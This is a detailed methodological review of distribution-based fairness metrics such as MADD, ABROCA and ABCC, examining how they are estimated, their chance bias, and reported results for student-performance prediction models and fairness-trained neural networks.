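Verger and colleagues' names for the two patterns imply more than a plot of scores can show. They describe unequal treatment as favoring or penalizing individuals because of the group they belong to. A plot can show that scores differ between groups, but not that group membership caused the difference. A model that uses gender and a model that uses only the number of clicks could give the same scores to groups A and B. The models in their study included gender and disability as features, but the plots do not show how much those features affected the scores.

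*What Is Fairness?* (2022) argues that fairness applies to the actions people take, and only indirectly to a model's predictions. In its example, two people have the same true chance of reoffending, but a model gives them different probabilities because of their ethnicity. If a court treats them differently as a result, it treats equals unequally. A difference between group means doesn't show that this has happened, because the plot doesn't show anyone's true chance. The consequences of a low score also depend on how it is used. One university can refuse a place to a student with a low predicted chance of passing, while another can offer the student tutoring.

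Other papers use similar terms differently. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) lists demographic parity under "disparate treatment", its heading for metrics that need no labels. It also lists fairness through unawareness there, which requires only that the model not use the sensitive attribute as an explicit input. A model can satisfy unawareness but violate demographic parity if other features are closely related to the attribute. Verger and colleagues use unequal treatment to mean only a difference in means, so groups A and C would show none even though their predictions violate demographic parity.

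"Stereotypical judgement" has a similar problem. A stereotype is usually a belief about a group, applied to its members regardless of their individual qualities. The students who all scored 0.7 partly fit this description, since the model gave each of them the group's average. But it did so because it had no useful information about them individually, and a tree can give many people the same score without using their group. "Mean gap" and "difference in local shape" describe the same plots without implying a cause.

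### Local height and local disparity

The word "local" also has different meanings across these papers. Verger and colleagues use it for the height of a histogram or density curve over one part of the scale, which depends only on the people who score there. Jin and colleagues use "local disparity" for the gap between the two cumulative curves at or near a score, which depends on everyone who scores at or below that point. Charpentier and colleagues' "localized" demographic parity also concerns cumulative distributions, but only at a few chosen thresholds.

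The cumulative gap and the difference in histogram height can be large in different places. The cumulative gap between A and B is greatest, at 0.4, for thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7. Nobody in either group scores 0.6, so both histograms have a height of 0 there if the bins are narrow enough. Between A and C, one of the largest differences in height is at 0.5, the score of 40% of A and 20% of C. The cumulative gap on either side of 0.5 is only 0.1, its smallest value for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9.

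The cumulative gap at any score is the sum of the signed differences in height up to and including that score. Subtracting A's proportions from C's gives differences of 0.2, −0.1, −0.2, −0.1 and 0.2, and their running totals are 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2 and 0. The difference in height at a score is therefore the change in the cumulative gap at that score, not the size of the gap.

Which of the two matters depends on the decision. If a university admits everyone with a score of at least 0.6, the cumulative gap gives the difference in admission rates, which is 0.1 between groups A and C. If it instead interviews borderline applicants with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, it interviews 40% of group A and 20% of group C, and the difference in local height gives this 0.2 gap directly.

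## Estimating the distance from a limited sample

The proportions for groups A, B and C are exact because we invented them. A real auditor has only a sample of scores, such as those of the students in a test set, and a different sample would give slightly different histograms. MADD adds up the absolute differences between the two groups' histograms, including differences that arise by chance. The amount due to chance depends on the number of people in each group and the width of the bins.

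### Wide bins and narrow bins

Wide bins hide differences because a surplus at one score cancels a deficit at another in the same bin. With two bins that meet at 0.5 instead of five bins, MADD falls from 0.8 to 0.4 for A and B, and from 0.8 to 0.2 for A and C.

When bins are narrow, chance alone can make MADD large. Suppose a model gives a thousand women and a thousand men scores from the same continuous distribution. If the auditor uses a million bins, hardly any bin will contain more than one person. Nearly every woman is then in a bin without men, so MADD is close to its maximum of 2. Splitting every bin in half never lowers MADD, so an auditor who wanted a large value could keep splitting the bins.

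### The best width in theory

In their first paper, Verger and colleagues left the width to the analyst's judgment. In the follow-up they call the width the bandwidth, $h$, and prove a theorem about its best value. The proof starts from an upper limit on the average error of MADD as an estimate of the true $L_1$ distance. For large groups, this limit is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi h}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_0}}\int\!\sqrt{f_0}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}\int\!\sqrt{f_1}\right)+\frac{h}{4}\left(\int|f_0'|+\int|f_1'|\right)$$

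where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the group sizes, $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the true densities, and $f_0'$ and $f_1'$ are their slopes. The first term comes from chance and grows as the bins get narrower, because each bin then contains fewer people. The second term comes from coarseness. It grows with the width of the bins and the steepness of the densities, because a flat bar is a poor approximation to a steep curve. The sum is smallest when $h$ is of the order

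$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{n_0}+\sqrt{n_1}}{\sqrt{n_0 n_1}}\right)^{2/3}$$

and the error is then at most of the same order. The fraction inside the brackets equals $1/\sqrt{n_0}+1/\sqrt{n_1}$, so the smaller group has more influence. If both groups become eight times as large, the best width halves, and so does the limit on the error.

"Of the order" means that the best width is some multiple of this expression. The multiple depends on how steep the densities are, which the auditor doesn't know. If both densities were flat, for example, the second term would vanish and a single bin would be best. Setting the multiple to 1 gives a width of 0.074 for two groups of 10,000, and 0.23, or about four bins, for groups of 1,450 and 140.

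The theorem also requires smooth densities, and some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Minimax Estimation of the $L_1$ Distance*, cite an older result about the game of guessing a person's group from their score. For any sample size and any method of estimating the best possible success rate, some distributions give an average error of nearly 25 percentage points. The best possible success rate is one half plus a quarter of the distance, so the corresponding error in the distance is nearly 1.

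### Searching for a stable value

Because the theorem does not give an exact width, Verger and colleagues look for a range of widths in which MADD barely changes. Their algorithm takes the MADD value for each number of bins, for example from 1 to 1,000. It considers every range of widths that contains at least 50 of these values and whose length is at least 0.45 times the theorem's expression. It selects the range where the MADD values have the smallest standard deviation, and the average MADD in that range is the final estimate. The researchers acknowledge that 50 and 0.45 are arbitrary, and users of their software can change both.

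They tested the search on simulated scores with a known distance, using 10,000 scores per group. One group's scores came from a skewed distribution with a peak near 0.27, and the other's came from a bell curve centered at 0.55. (The printed formula puts the center at 0.055, which looks like a typo because 0.55 reproduces the reported distance.) The search selected bin widths from 0.007 to 0.040 (about 142 to 25 bins) and gave a stable value of 1.19, which matches the true distance. The error grew quickly at widths above about 0.1, so they advise using at least ten bins. The selected range is 0.033 wide, the minimum that the algorithm allows for groups of this size, so its limits partly reflect the 0.45 setting.

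They also varied the number of people, from 148 to almost two million, and repeated each simulation 50 times. The error was about 0.08 with 403 people and 0.028 with 2,981. They conclude that MADD works for small datasets as well as large ones.

But in these simulations the two groups were the same size and differed a great deal. A distance of 1.19 means that someone could guess a person's group from their predicted probability and be right 80% of the time. A large difference makes the distance easier to estimate. If a bin truly contains 12% of one group and 4% of the other, chance sometimes makes the measured gap larger than 8 percentage points and sometimes smaller, and over many bins these errors largely cancel. If the bin truly contains 8% of each group, a chance gap in either direction adds to MADD, so the errors accumulate over many bins.

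### The value to expect when groups do not differ

How large would MADD be if two groups had exactly the same distribution? The following calculation is ours. Suppose both groups' scores are spread evenly over $m$ bins, so that each bin contains a share of about $1/m$ of each group. In a random sample, the difference between the two shares in a bin has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{(1/m)(1/n_0+1/n_1)}$. For a bell-shaped error centered on 0, the average size, ignoring the sign, is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the standard deviation. Adding this up over $m$ bins gives

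$$\text{expected MADD} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2m}{\pi}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)}$$

The table shows the result for three pairs of groups. The groups in the first pair are about the same sizes as the groups without and with a declared disability in the test data for one Open University course. The second pair has the same total number of people, split equally.

| Bins in use | 1,450 and 140 people | 795 and 795 people | 10,000 and 10,000 people |
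|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

With 100 bins, the model would seem to treat the groups of 1,450 and 140 people very differently, although their true distance is 0. The MADD varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so a value of 0.7 would be ordinary for identical groups and 0.85 would be unusual. A MADD of 0.7 corresponds to a success rate of 67.5% in the guessing game for the people whose scores went into the histograms, but the rate would be 50% for new people.

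By the same formula, identical groups would have an average MADD of 0.25 with 403 people split equally between them and only ten bins. That is about three times the error of 0.08 that Verger and colleagues found in their simulation for very different groups of the same size.

The chance level depends on the number of bins that contain people, not the number that the auditor sets. A decision tree that gives only three scores fills three bins, even if the auditor uses 100. For groups of 1,450 and 140, its chance level is about 0.12 (0.10 in a more exact calculation), compared with 0.7 for a logistic regression whose scores fill all 100 bins. The tree would therefore look much fairer even if neither model distinguished between the groups. Comparing MADD across types of model is unreliable unless the auditor knows the chance level of each.

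Subtracting the chance level from MADD does not reliably give the true distance, because chance adds much less when the groups really differ. A logistic regression with a MADD of 1.5 and a chance level of 0.7 could have a true distance close to 1.5.

Jiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from statistical theory about "plug-in" estimates, which insert the observed proportions into the formula for the distance, as MADD does. With $S$ categories and $n$ people in each group, the worst-case error is of the order $\sqrt{S/n}$, so the estimate is reliable only if there are many more people than categories. They also construct a better estimator that uses a different calculation for categories where the two groups have nearly equal proportions, because the plug-in estimate is least accurate there. Its worst-case error with $n$ people is about the same as the plug-in estimate's with $n \ln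 n$. For 140 people, $n \ln n$ is nearly 700, but the result describes how errors shrink in general, so the exact gain may differ.

### A stable value can still be too high

The search algorithm finds a value that changes little with the bin width, but that value may still be wrong on average. For a tree with three scores, MADD is the same at every width narrow enough to separate them, but it still includes the part due to chance. With continuous scores, MADD reaches a misleading plateau at 2 once the bins are so narrow that none contains members of both groups. The algorithm's minimum range makes it less likely to select this plateau but does not remove the bias at moderate widths.

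The requirement of 50 MADD values can add to the bias. Getting 50 values from different numbers of bins means using 50 or more bins at least once, which makes the bins 0.02 wide or narrower. With 50 bins, groups of 1,450 and 140 drawn from the same distribution would have a MADD of about 0.5. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because it describes how the error shrinks as both groups grow, not whether a particular sample is large enough.

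Estimation choices can also change which model looks fairest. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, compared ways of estimating the ratio between two groups' densities. They ranked 22 regression models by independence on each of three datasets. The rankings agreed almost perfectly when they estimated the ratio with ordinary logistic regression and with ridge regression, a closely related method. When they used a more flexible version of logistic regression instead, the new rankings' correlations with the ordinary logistic rankings were only 0.15, −0.35 and 0.13. In their simulations the disagreements grew as the groups moved further apart, so they have a different cause from the chance bias in MADD, which is worst when groups are alike.

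### A permutation test

A permutation test shows how large MADD would be if group membership had nothing to do with the scores. The auditor keeps every student's score but shuffles the group memberships, so each group has the same size but random members. She calculates MADD for the shuffled groups, then repeats the shuffle and calculation several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which MADD is at least as large as in the real data.

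Suppose three women all score 0.2 and three men all score 0.8, which gives the maximum MADD of 2. There are 20 ways to divide six people into a first and a second group of three, and two of them separate the scores completely. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, so even the largest possible MADD is weak evidence with only six people.

Borchers developed this test for ABROCA, the label-based metric from education research, in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025), and suggests extending it to MADD. Like MADD, ABROCA adds up absolute differences, so chance inflates it too. In *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024), Borchers and Baker simulated a model that was equally good at ranking students in both groups, so the true ABROCA was 0. The median estimate was 0.08 with 100 people in the test set, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000.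 With 100 people, even the lower end of the 95% range was 0.03, so a researcher could easily conclude that the model was biased.

The test suits MADD well because it needs no outcome labels or assumptions about smoothness. Shuffling leaves the scores unchanged, so each model, such as a tree or a logistic regression, gets its own chance level. The average MADD over all the shuffles estimates this level without our assumption that scores are spread evenly. If the auditor used the search algorithm to select the bandwidth, she needs to run it again for each shuffle. Otherwise she would be comparing a MADD whose bandwidth was selected for its own data with MADDs whose bandwidth was selected for other data.

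A high p-value does not show that a model is fair, because the sample may be too small to reveal a real difference. Borchers measured how often his test detected real differences in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen passing student above a failing one. With 1,000 people in two equal groups, the test reached the usual goal of detecting 80% of them only if the AUCs differed by at least 0.1. For a difference of 0.05, it often needed well over 2,000 people. When one group made up 90% of the data, it often missed a difference of 0.1 even with 2,000. These figures are for ABROCA, and MADD could need quite different sample sizes. An auditor can find them in the same way, by simulating groups with a known difference and counting how often the test detects it.

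### Bootstrap intervals

The permutation test assesses only whether there is a difference. To estimate how precisely they have measured it, researchers often use the bootstrap. The auditor draws a new sample from each group at random, with replacement, so some people appear several times and others not at all. She recalculates the metric, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

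*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early-warning systems for students, uses 5,000 bootstrap samples for each group-level metric. It keeps each method's learned parameters fixed, so the intervals reflect uncertainty about the people in the test data but not the effects of retraining. The smallest group, students of unknown gender, has 42 members. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) both warn that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples.

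Bootstrap resampling also inflates MADD, though it does not inflate simple rates such as the share of students who receive a positive prediction. The original histograms already contain chance differences, and resampling adds more. If the true distance is 0, the average bootstrap MADD can be up to about 1.4 times the original value. In that case, with groups of 1,450 and 140 students and 100 bins, the original MADD would be about 0.7 and the bootstrap values would center close to 1. The bootstrap interval could then exclude both the true distance of 0 and the value the auditor measured.

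The auditor can partly correct the estimate by subtracting the increase that resampling caused. In this example, this would lower it from 0.7 to about 0.4, which is still far from 0. Because MADD is never negative, a bootstrap interval is also a poor way to test whether the distance is 0. She should use the permutation test for that, and rely on the bootstrap only when MADD is well above its chance level.

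### How quickly the errors shrink

ABPC, the version of the distance that uses smoothed curves, and ABCC, the area between cumulative curves, also have estimation errors. Han and colleagues derive limits on the average squared error of both. For a total of $N$ people, the limit is of the order $N^{-4/5}$ for ABPC and $N^{-1}$ for ABCC. Taking square roots gives the order of a typical error, which we can compare with the theorem for MADD:

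| Measure | Order of a typical error | Increase in sample size that halves it |
|---|---|---|
| MADD | $N^{-1/3}$ | 8 times |
| ABPC | $N^{-2/5}$ | 5.7 times |
| ABCC | $N^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |

These orders are upper limits on the error for large samples, so the error can shrink faster. In the simulation by Verger and colleagues, MADD's error shrank about as fast as $N^{-1/2}$, because the groups were so different that most chance errors canceled. The faster rate for ABPC requires smoother densities than the rate for MADD.

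Han and colleagues also compared ABPC and ABCC on simulated data, and ABCC had the smaller error relative to its true value. Their simulated groups had different average scores, so the experiment does not show how large the error is when groups are identical. We calculate that, with evenly spread scores and groups of 1,450 and 140, ABCC would average about 0.03 when its true value is 0. The largest gap between the cumulative curves would average about 0.08, and both values are small compared with the maximum of 1. A chance surplus at one score and a chance deficit just above it both add to MADD, but they soon cancel in the cumulative curves.

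Real differences can cancel in the same way. Suppose 20% of one group scores between 0.50 and 0.55 and nobody between 0.55 and 0.60, while the reverse is true of the other group. If the remaining scores are spread evenly, the true ABCC is only 0.01, which an auditor could hardly distinguish from chance with groups of 1,450 and 140. With 20 bins, MADD would be about 0.67, compared with about 0.32 for identical groups, so a permutation test would very probably detect the difference.

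## What the metrics have found in real models

### Two courses at the Open University

The first MADD values for real students come from the Open University study by Verger and colleagues. Their data covered seven courses in 2013 and 2014. They removed the 24% of records that belonged to students who had withdrawn, and counted a distinction as a pass. Their models therefore predict who will pass among students who stay to the end. If students with disabilities withdraw more often than others, the comparison does not show it.

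The researchers chose two courses in which gender was closely related to the other features: BBB, in social sciences, and FFF, in science and technology. The groups differed greatly in size:

| | BBB | FFF |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the test data | 1,590 | 1,422 |
| Women | 88.4% | 17.8% |
| Students with a declared disability | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| Students labelled "more deprived" | 57.7% | 53.1% |

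For each course, they trained a logistic regression, a nearest-neighbor model, a decision tree and a naive Bayes classifier on 70% of the students, and calculated the metrics on the other 30%. Gender, poverty and disability were among the eight inputs. In the follow-up paper, Verger and colleagues acknowledge that training on demographic information is questionable, but they kept it to understand its role in the predictions. Always predicting a pass would have been right for about 70% of students. Naive Bayes did worse than this, at 62%, and the other models did better, with the decision tree reaching 93%.

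### How ABROCA works

Verger and colleagues compared MADD with ABROCA, the Absolute Between-ROC Area, which Gardner, Brooks and Baker introduced in 2019. ABROCA starts from each group's ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold for predicting a pass falls from 1 to 0. The true-positive rate is the share of passing students whom the model predicts will pass, and the false-positive rate is the share of failing students whom it predicts will pass. Both rise from 0 to 1 as the threshold falls. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a random passing student scores higher than a random failing one.

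ABROCA is the area between the two groups' curves:

$$\text{ABROCA} = \int_0^1 \left| \text{ROC}_0(x) - \text{ROC}_1(x) \right| dx$$

Here $\text{ROC}_0(x)$ is the true-positive rate in one group when its false-positive rate is $x$. ABROCA is 0 when the two groups' curves coincide, and it cannot exceed 0.5 unless the model does worse than random guessing in one of the groups. Like MADD, it doesn't show which group the model serves worse, so researchers have to look at the groups separately to find out. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024), a study of Danish college admissions, the models were generally biased against historically disadvantaged groups, but for sex the bias was against men.

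ABROCA captures the severity of errors in the earlier example of groups D and E, so Verger and colleagues are wrong to say that metrics based on predictive performance cannot. The two groups have equal error rates at a threshold of 0.5, but the errors in group E are more severe. In group D, every passing student scores higher than every failing student, so the AUC is 1. In group E, 10 of the 90 passing students score 0.05, below all the failing students, so the AUC is 80/90, or 0.89. ABROCA is 0.11 in both versions of the example, while MADD is 0.2 in one and 0 in the other.

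ABROCA has a different limitation. It compares the groups at equal false-positive rates, which they may reach at very different thresholds. Suppose that in one group the failing students score 0.2 and the passing students 0.4, while in another group they score 0.6 and 0.8. The model ranks the students perfectly within each group, so ABROCA is 0. But MADD is 2, and with a threshold of 0.5 the model predicts that everyone in the first group will fail and everyone in the second will pass.

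A logistic regression that has group membership as an input adds the same amount to the total $z$ of everyone in one group. This raises or lowers all their scores without changing their order, so with the other weights fixed, ABROCA is the same however large that amount is.

### Similar ABROCA, different MADD

The table gives the original results for both courses.

| Course and model | MADD, gender | MADD, poverty | MADD, disability | ABROCA, gender | ABROCA, poverty | ABROCA, disability |
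|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBB, logistic regression | 1.72 | 1.85 | 1.57 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| BBB, nearest neighbor | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| BBB, decision tree | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| BBB, naive Bayes | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.37 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| FFF, logistic regression | 1.18 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| FFF, nearest neighbor | 1.06 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
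| FFF, decision tree | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| FFF, naive Bayes | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The main contrast is for poverty in BBB, where the logistic regression and the decision tree both have an ABROCA of 0.03 but have MADDs of 1.85 and 0.85. The two poverty groups' histograms overlap by 7.5% for the logistic regression and 57.5% for the tree. Chance cannot explain either MADD. With about 670 and 920 students in the groups, we estimate that chance alone would produce a MADD of roughly 0.4 for a model whose scores fill 100 bins and 0.07 for a tree with three scores.

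The two metrics have no consistent relationship across the twelve combinations of model and attribute. We calculate a correlation of −0.37 in BBB and 0.31 in FFF, but with only twelve values, neither is clearly different from 0.

Verger and colleagues conclude that fair predictive performance does not guarantee fair behavior. They take a low ABROCA to show fair performance, by which they mean similar numbers of errors in both groups. But a low ABROCA shows only that the model ranks students about equally well within each group. The paper does not report each group's error rates at the threshold of 0.5. These could be very unequal for the logistic regression, so simply comparing them might also have revealed a problem. The results therefore support a narrower conclusion, that ranking students about equally well within each group does not guarantee similar scores across groups.

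The ABROCA values are also too small to separate the models reliably. Borchers and Baker found that chance alone can produce large ABROCA values even when a model ranks both groups equally well. Borchers found that real differences are harder to detect when the groups differ in size or when one outcome is more common than the other, and about 70% of these students passed. Verger and colleagues found that ABROCA barely distinguishes between the models in FFF. The models may be similar in this respect, or the test set may be too small to show a difference.

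### Is the decision tree the fairest model?

Verger and colleagues write that the two metrics together provide "strong evidence" that the decision tree is the fairest model in both courses. ABROCA does not support this for BBB, where the tree averages 0.05 and both logistic regression and naive Bayes average 0.03.

The tree's MADD is also low partly because it gives few distinct scores. Merging several scores into one can lower MADD but never raise it. Groups A and B, for example, have a MADD of 0.8 and a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.18. Suppose a model gave a score of 1 to everyone who now scores at least 0.4, and 0 to everyone else. Then 70% of group A and 90% of group B would score 1. MADD would fall to 0.4, but the Wasserstein distance would rise to 0.20, because the remaining difference between the groups would span the whole scale.

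The follow-up paper gives 0, 0.5 and 1 as examples of the tree's scores. If these were its only scores, a MADD of 0.85 would mean that 42.5% of one poverty group would need their scores changed by at least 0.5 to match the other group's distribution. The Wasserstein distance would then be at least 0.21. For the logistic regression, nearly everyone's score would have to change, but perhaps by much less. Its Wasserstein distance could therefore be smaller than the tree's, which would reverse the ranking. Neither paper reports the Wasserstein distance or the size of the mean gap.

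Naive Bayes had the lowest MADD for gender in both courses, 0.52 and 0.56. Verger and colleagues explain this by saying that the model was bad at telling any students apart, but its results for disability do not fit that explanation. Its MADD for disability was 1.37 in BBB, the second-highest after logistic regression, and 0.90 in FFF. In both courses, this was higher than the MADD of the decision tree and the nearest-neighbor model.

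Surprisingly, the plots for poverty in BBB show that all the models except naive Bayes gave lower average scores to the students labelled "less deprived". The researchers gave this label to students below the 50% mark of the deprivation index. In the official English index, however, low ranks belong to the most deprived areas, so the researchers may have reversed the two labels. Correcting the labels would not change MADD, but it would reverse the finding about which students the models favored.

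### The 2024 recalculation

In the follow-up paper, Verger and colleagues recalculated every value using their search for a stable bandwidth. The tree and nearest-neighbor results did not change, because these models give so few distinct scores. The logistic regression's MADD for poverty in BBB also stayed at 1.85, even though the new estimate includes bins as wide as 0.067. The two groups' scores therefore probably differ by more than a very small amount.

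The models' averages changed by at most 0.02 in BBB. In FFF, the average for logistic regression fell from 1.12 to 1.01, mainly because its MADD for disability dropped from 1.12 to 0.92. Such a drop would be expected if chance inflated the original value. Only about 118 students in the FFF test data had declared a disability, and the chance level for a group this small is close to 0.8 with 100 bins. The recalculated 0.92 probably still includes a real difference, because it comes from wider bins, which have a lower chance level. Naive Bayes also had its largest drop in FFF for disability, from 0.90 to 0.82.

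The recalculation rules out a badly chosen bin width as the main source of the results, but it uses the same students and models. Both papers rely on a single split into training and test data and report no confidence intervals or significance tests. These limitations matter little for a contrast as large as 1.85 against 0.85, but more for the researchers' finding that disability is the attribute on which the tree is fairest in BBB, with a MADD of 0.65 against 0.69 for gender. The smaller disability group has about 140 students, so chance could easily produce a difference of 0.04.

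### Unequal data and unequal scores

The researchers also concluded that bias in the data and bias in the models are not directly related. They had expected the largest differences for disability, because so few students had declared one, and for gender, because it correlated with the results in BBB. But in BBB, poverty had the highest average MADD (1.18), followed by disability (1.13) and gender (1.02). In FFF, gender had the highest average (0.89), as expected.

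Three attributes in two courses are too few to show that no relationship exists. Group size is also a weak measure of data bias here, because MADD compares proportions, and a small group won't necessarily have different scores from a large one. Differences in pass rates, or in how much the groups use the online material, are more likely to produce different scores. Comparing these differences with MADD across all seven courses would have tested the conclusion better.

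The third conclusion is that models trained on the same data can treat groups very differently. BBB provides good evidence for this, with a MADD for gender of 1.72 for the logistic regression and 0.52 for naive Bayes. Comparisons with the tree and the nearest-neighbor model are less informative, because the models differ in the number of possible scores as well as in how they treat the groups.

### Neural networks trained to be fair

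Han and colleagues tested whether methods that reduce the usual measures of disparity also make the groups' whole distributions of predicted probabilities more similar. They used four tabular datasets and split each into training and test data in ten ways. They compared ordinary neural networks with the two adjusted kinds described earlier, one trained with a penalty on the mean gap and the other with adversarial training.

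The difference is clearest in the earlier employment example, where the penalty reduced the mean gap between women and men by 94% but reduced ABCC by only 54% and ABPC by 47%, from 0.4218 to 0.2240. Adversarial training instead lowered ABPC to 0.0367. This advantage did not show in the gap in decision rates at a threshold of 0.5, which was 0.0102 with the penalty and 0.0115 with adversarial training.

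The table gives results for three other comparisons, including one from CelebA, the collection of face photographs.

| Data and measure | No adjustment | Penalty on the mean gap | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender: mean gap | 0.2593 | 0.0130 | 0.0056 |
| Adult, gender: decision-rate gap at 0.5 | 0.2184 | 0.1558 | 0.0031 |
| Adult, gender: ABPC | 0.9862 | 0.8062 | 0.8792 |
| Adult, race: ABPC | 0.6465 | 0.6221 | 0.2126 |
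| Adult, race: ABCC | 0.2003 | 0.1079 | 0.0260 |
| CelebA: mean gap | 0.4411 | 0.1402 | 0.1215 |
| CelebA: ABPC | 0.4670 | 0.6569 | 0.1673 |
| CelebA: ABCC | 0.4411 | 0.1721 | 0.1215 |

For gender in the Adult data, the penalty reduced the mean gap by 95% but left most of the gap in decision rates at a threshold of 0.5. A developer who reported only the mean gap would not have shown that women and men still received positive predictions at rates almost 16 percentage points apart. For race, the penalty reduced ABCC by almost half but ABPC by only 4%, so the groups' scores moved closer together without overlapping much more. Jin and colleagues found a similar discrepancy on the Adult data between ABCC and the largest cumulative gap.

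The adversarial result for gender is very unstable. ABPC averaged 0.8792 over the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.4322, although the mean gap was only 0.0056. This is probably because the network gave almost everyone nearly the same score. Its accuracy was 76.3%, and about three quarters of the people in this dataset earn no more than $50,000, so predicting a low income for everyone would be almost as accurate. If women's scores form a narrow spike at 0.24 and men's form another at 0.25, ABPC is close to 2. A tiny shift in the next run can make the spikes coincide and bring ABPC close to 0. Smoothing does not prevent this, because Han and colleagues' code uses Scott's rule, which smooths less when a group's scores are less spread out.

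In the CelebA comparison, the penalty may well have reduced the true distance between the densities, even though the estimated ABPC rose from 0.4670 to 0.6569. The starting value is the impossible estimate mentioned earlier, which is less than twice the mean gap and therefore too low. The ordinary network's ABPC for gender in the income data from the American census survey is also too low, at 0.1474, because twice its mean gap was 0.1594. ABCC avoids this problem, and in the CelebA comparison it fell by 61%.

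Han and colleagues conclude that the tension between fairness and accuracy is greater than researchers had thought. Adversarial training usually brought the distributions closest together, but it lowered average accuracy by four percentage points for employment, and from 79.1% to 59.5% for CelebA. When the researchers varied the strength of adversarial training and of the penalty, the penalty preserved more accuracy, while adversarial training could reach a lower ABCC. A better method than these two might achieve the same ABCC with a smaller loss of accuracy, so the results do not establish the paper's claim that the tension is inherent.

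### Removing disability from the inputs

The models in the first MADD study used the sensitive attributes as inputs, so the results do not show how much those inputs mattered. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* provides some evidence for disability in course BBB. It compares a model that uses disability with an "unaware" model that leaves it out, and with a "counterfactual" model that also leaves out anything disability influences. An algorithm estimated these influences from the data. For this course, it found that disability influences only a student's highest previous education, so the counterfactual model leaves out disability and education.

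| | Uses disability | Unaware | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADD | 0.5868 | 0.3194 | 0.2763 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.0722 | 0.0342 | 0.0337 |
| ABROCA | 0.1019 | 0.0219 | 0.0181 |
| AUC of a random forest | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

On these figures, most of the improvement came from leaving out disability, which roughly halved both distances between the score distributions and hardly affected how well a random forest ranked the students. Leaving out education as well lowered the forest's AUC by 0.06 but reduced the Wasserstein distance by only 0.0005 and MADD by 0.0431. The study gives no intervals that would show whether the drop in MADD is more than chance.

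The MADD of 0.5868 is below all four original values for disability in BBB, which ranged from 0.65 to 1.57. The lower value does not show that the newer model treats students with disabilities more equally than the older ones, because the 2025 study calculated MADD from smoothed curves instead of bins, and its models did not use the number of clicks or previous attempts.

The study also compares grade predictions for American law students and Portuguese secondary-school pupils. It reports Wasserstein distances of 1.0340 for law school and 0.7251 for mathematics, and describes the Open University data as relatively fair because its distance is only 0.0722. But these distances are in different units: the law school grades are standardized, the Portuguese grades run from 0 to 20, and the Open University scores are probabilities. Dividing the mathematics distance by 20 gives 0.036, about half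 the Open University distance.

For mathematics, leaving out gender raised the distance slightly, to 0.7358. The counterfactual model reduced it to 0.1161, but it also left out both earlier grades, study time and absences. The typical error of the linear regression (its root mean squared error) rose from about 2 to 4.2 grade points. The standard deviation of the final grades is about 4.6, so this model did little better than predicting the average grade for every pupil. Predictions that barely vary will be close together in any two groups, whether or not the causal reasoning behind the model is correct.

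### Students from different regions

Švábenský, Verger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in Models for Predicting Academic Performance of Filipino Students*, compared students from different parts of the Philippines and found no unfairness toward students from any region. They grouped students by where they accessed their online courses, assuming that this was a good indication of regional background. A student who had moved to another region to study would therefore count as coming from that region.

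According to the follow-up paper on MADD, this study extended the metric to regression. The formula can stay the same, because it uses only the proportion of each group in each bin. But the auditor has to choose a common range for the predictions, since they no longer lie between 0 and 1, and a bin width that suits the new scale. A width of 0.01 divides the range from 0 to 1 into 100 bins, but would divide grades out of 20 into 2,000.

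### Measuring disagreement between metrics

In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) tried to measure how often fairness metrics conflict. He used two face recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace, which score the similarity of two photographs. If the score is above a threshold, the model decides that both show the same person. The photographs had no demographic labels, so he divided people into four groups by the first letter of their names. The experiment can therefore test how the metrics behave, but not whether the models are biased against any demographic group.

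Alsayed's Fairness Disagreement Index compares metrics two at a time. It rescales each metric to run from 0 to 1, then averages, for each pair, how differently the two metrics score the groups and how differently they rank them. A value of 0 means perfect agreement. The index was between 1.10 and 1.14 for FaceNet at thresholds from 0.20 to 0.28, and between 0.99 and 1.05 for ArcFace. Alsayed concludes that the metrics disagree substantially and that researchers should not rely on a single one.

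However, his example results for the four groups show almost complete agreement:

| Group | Accuracy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–F | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| G–L | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| M–R | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| S–Z | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

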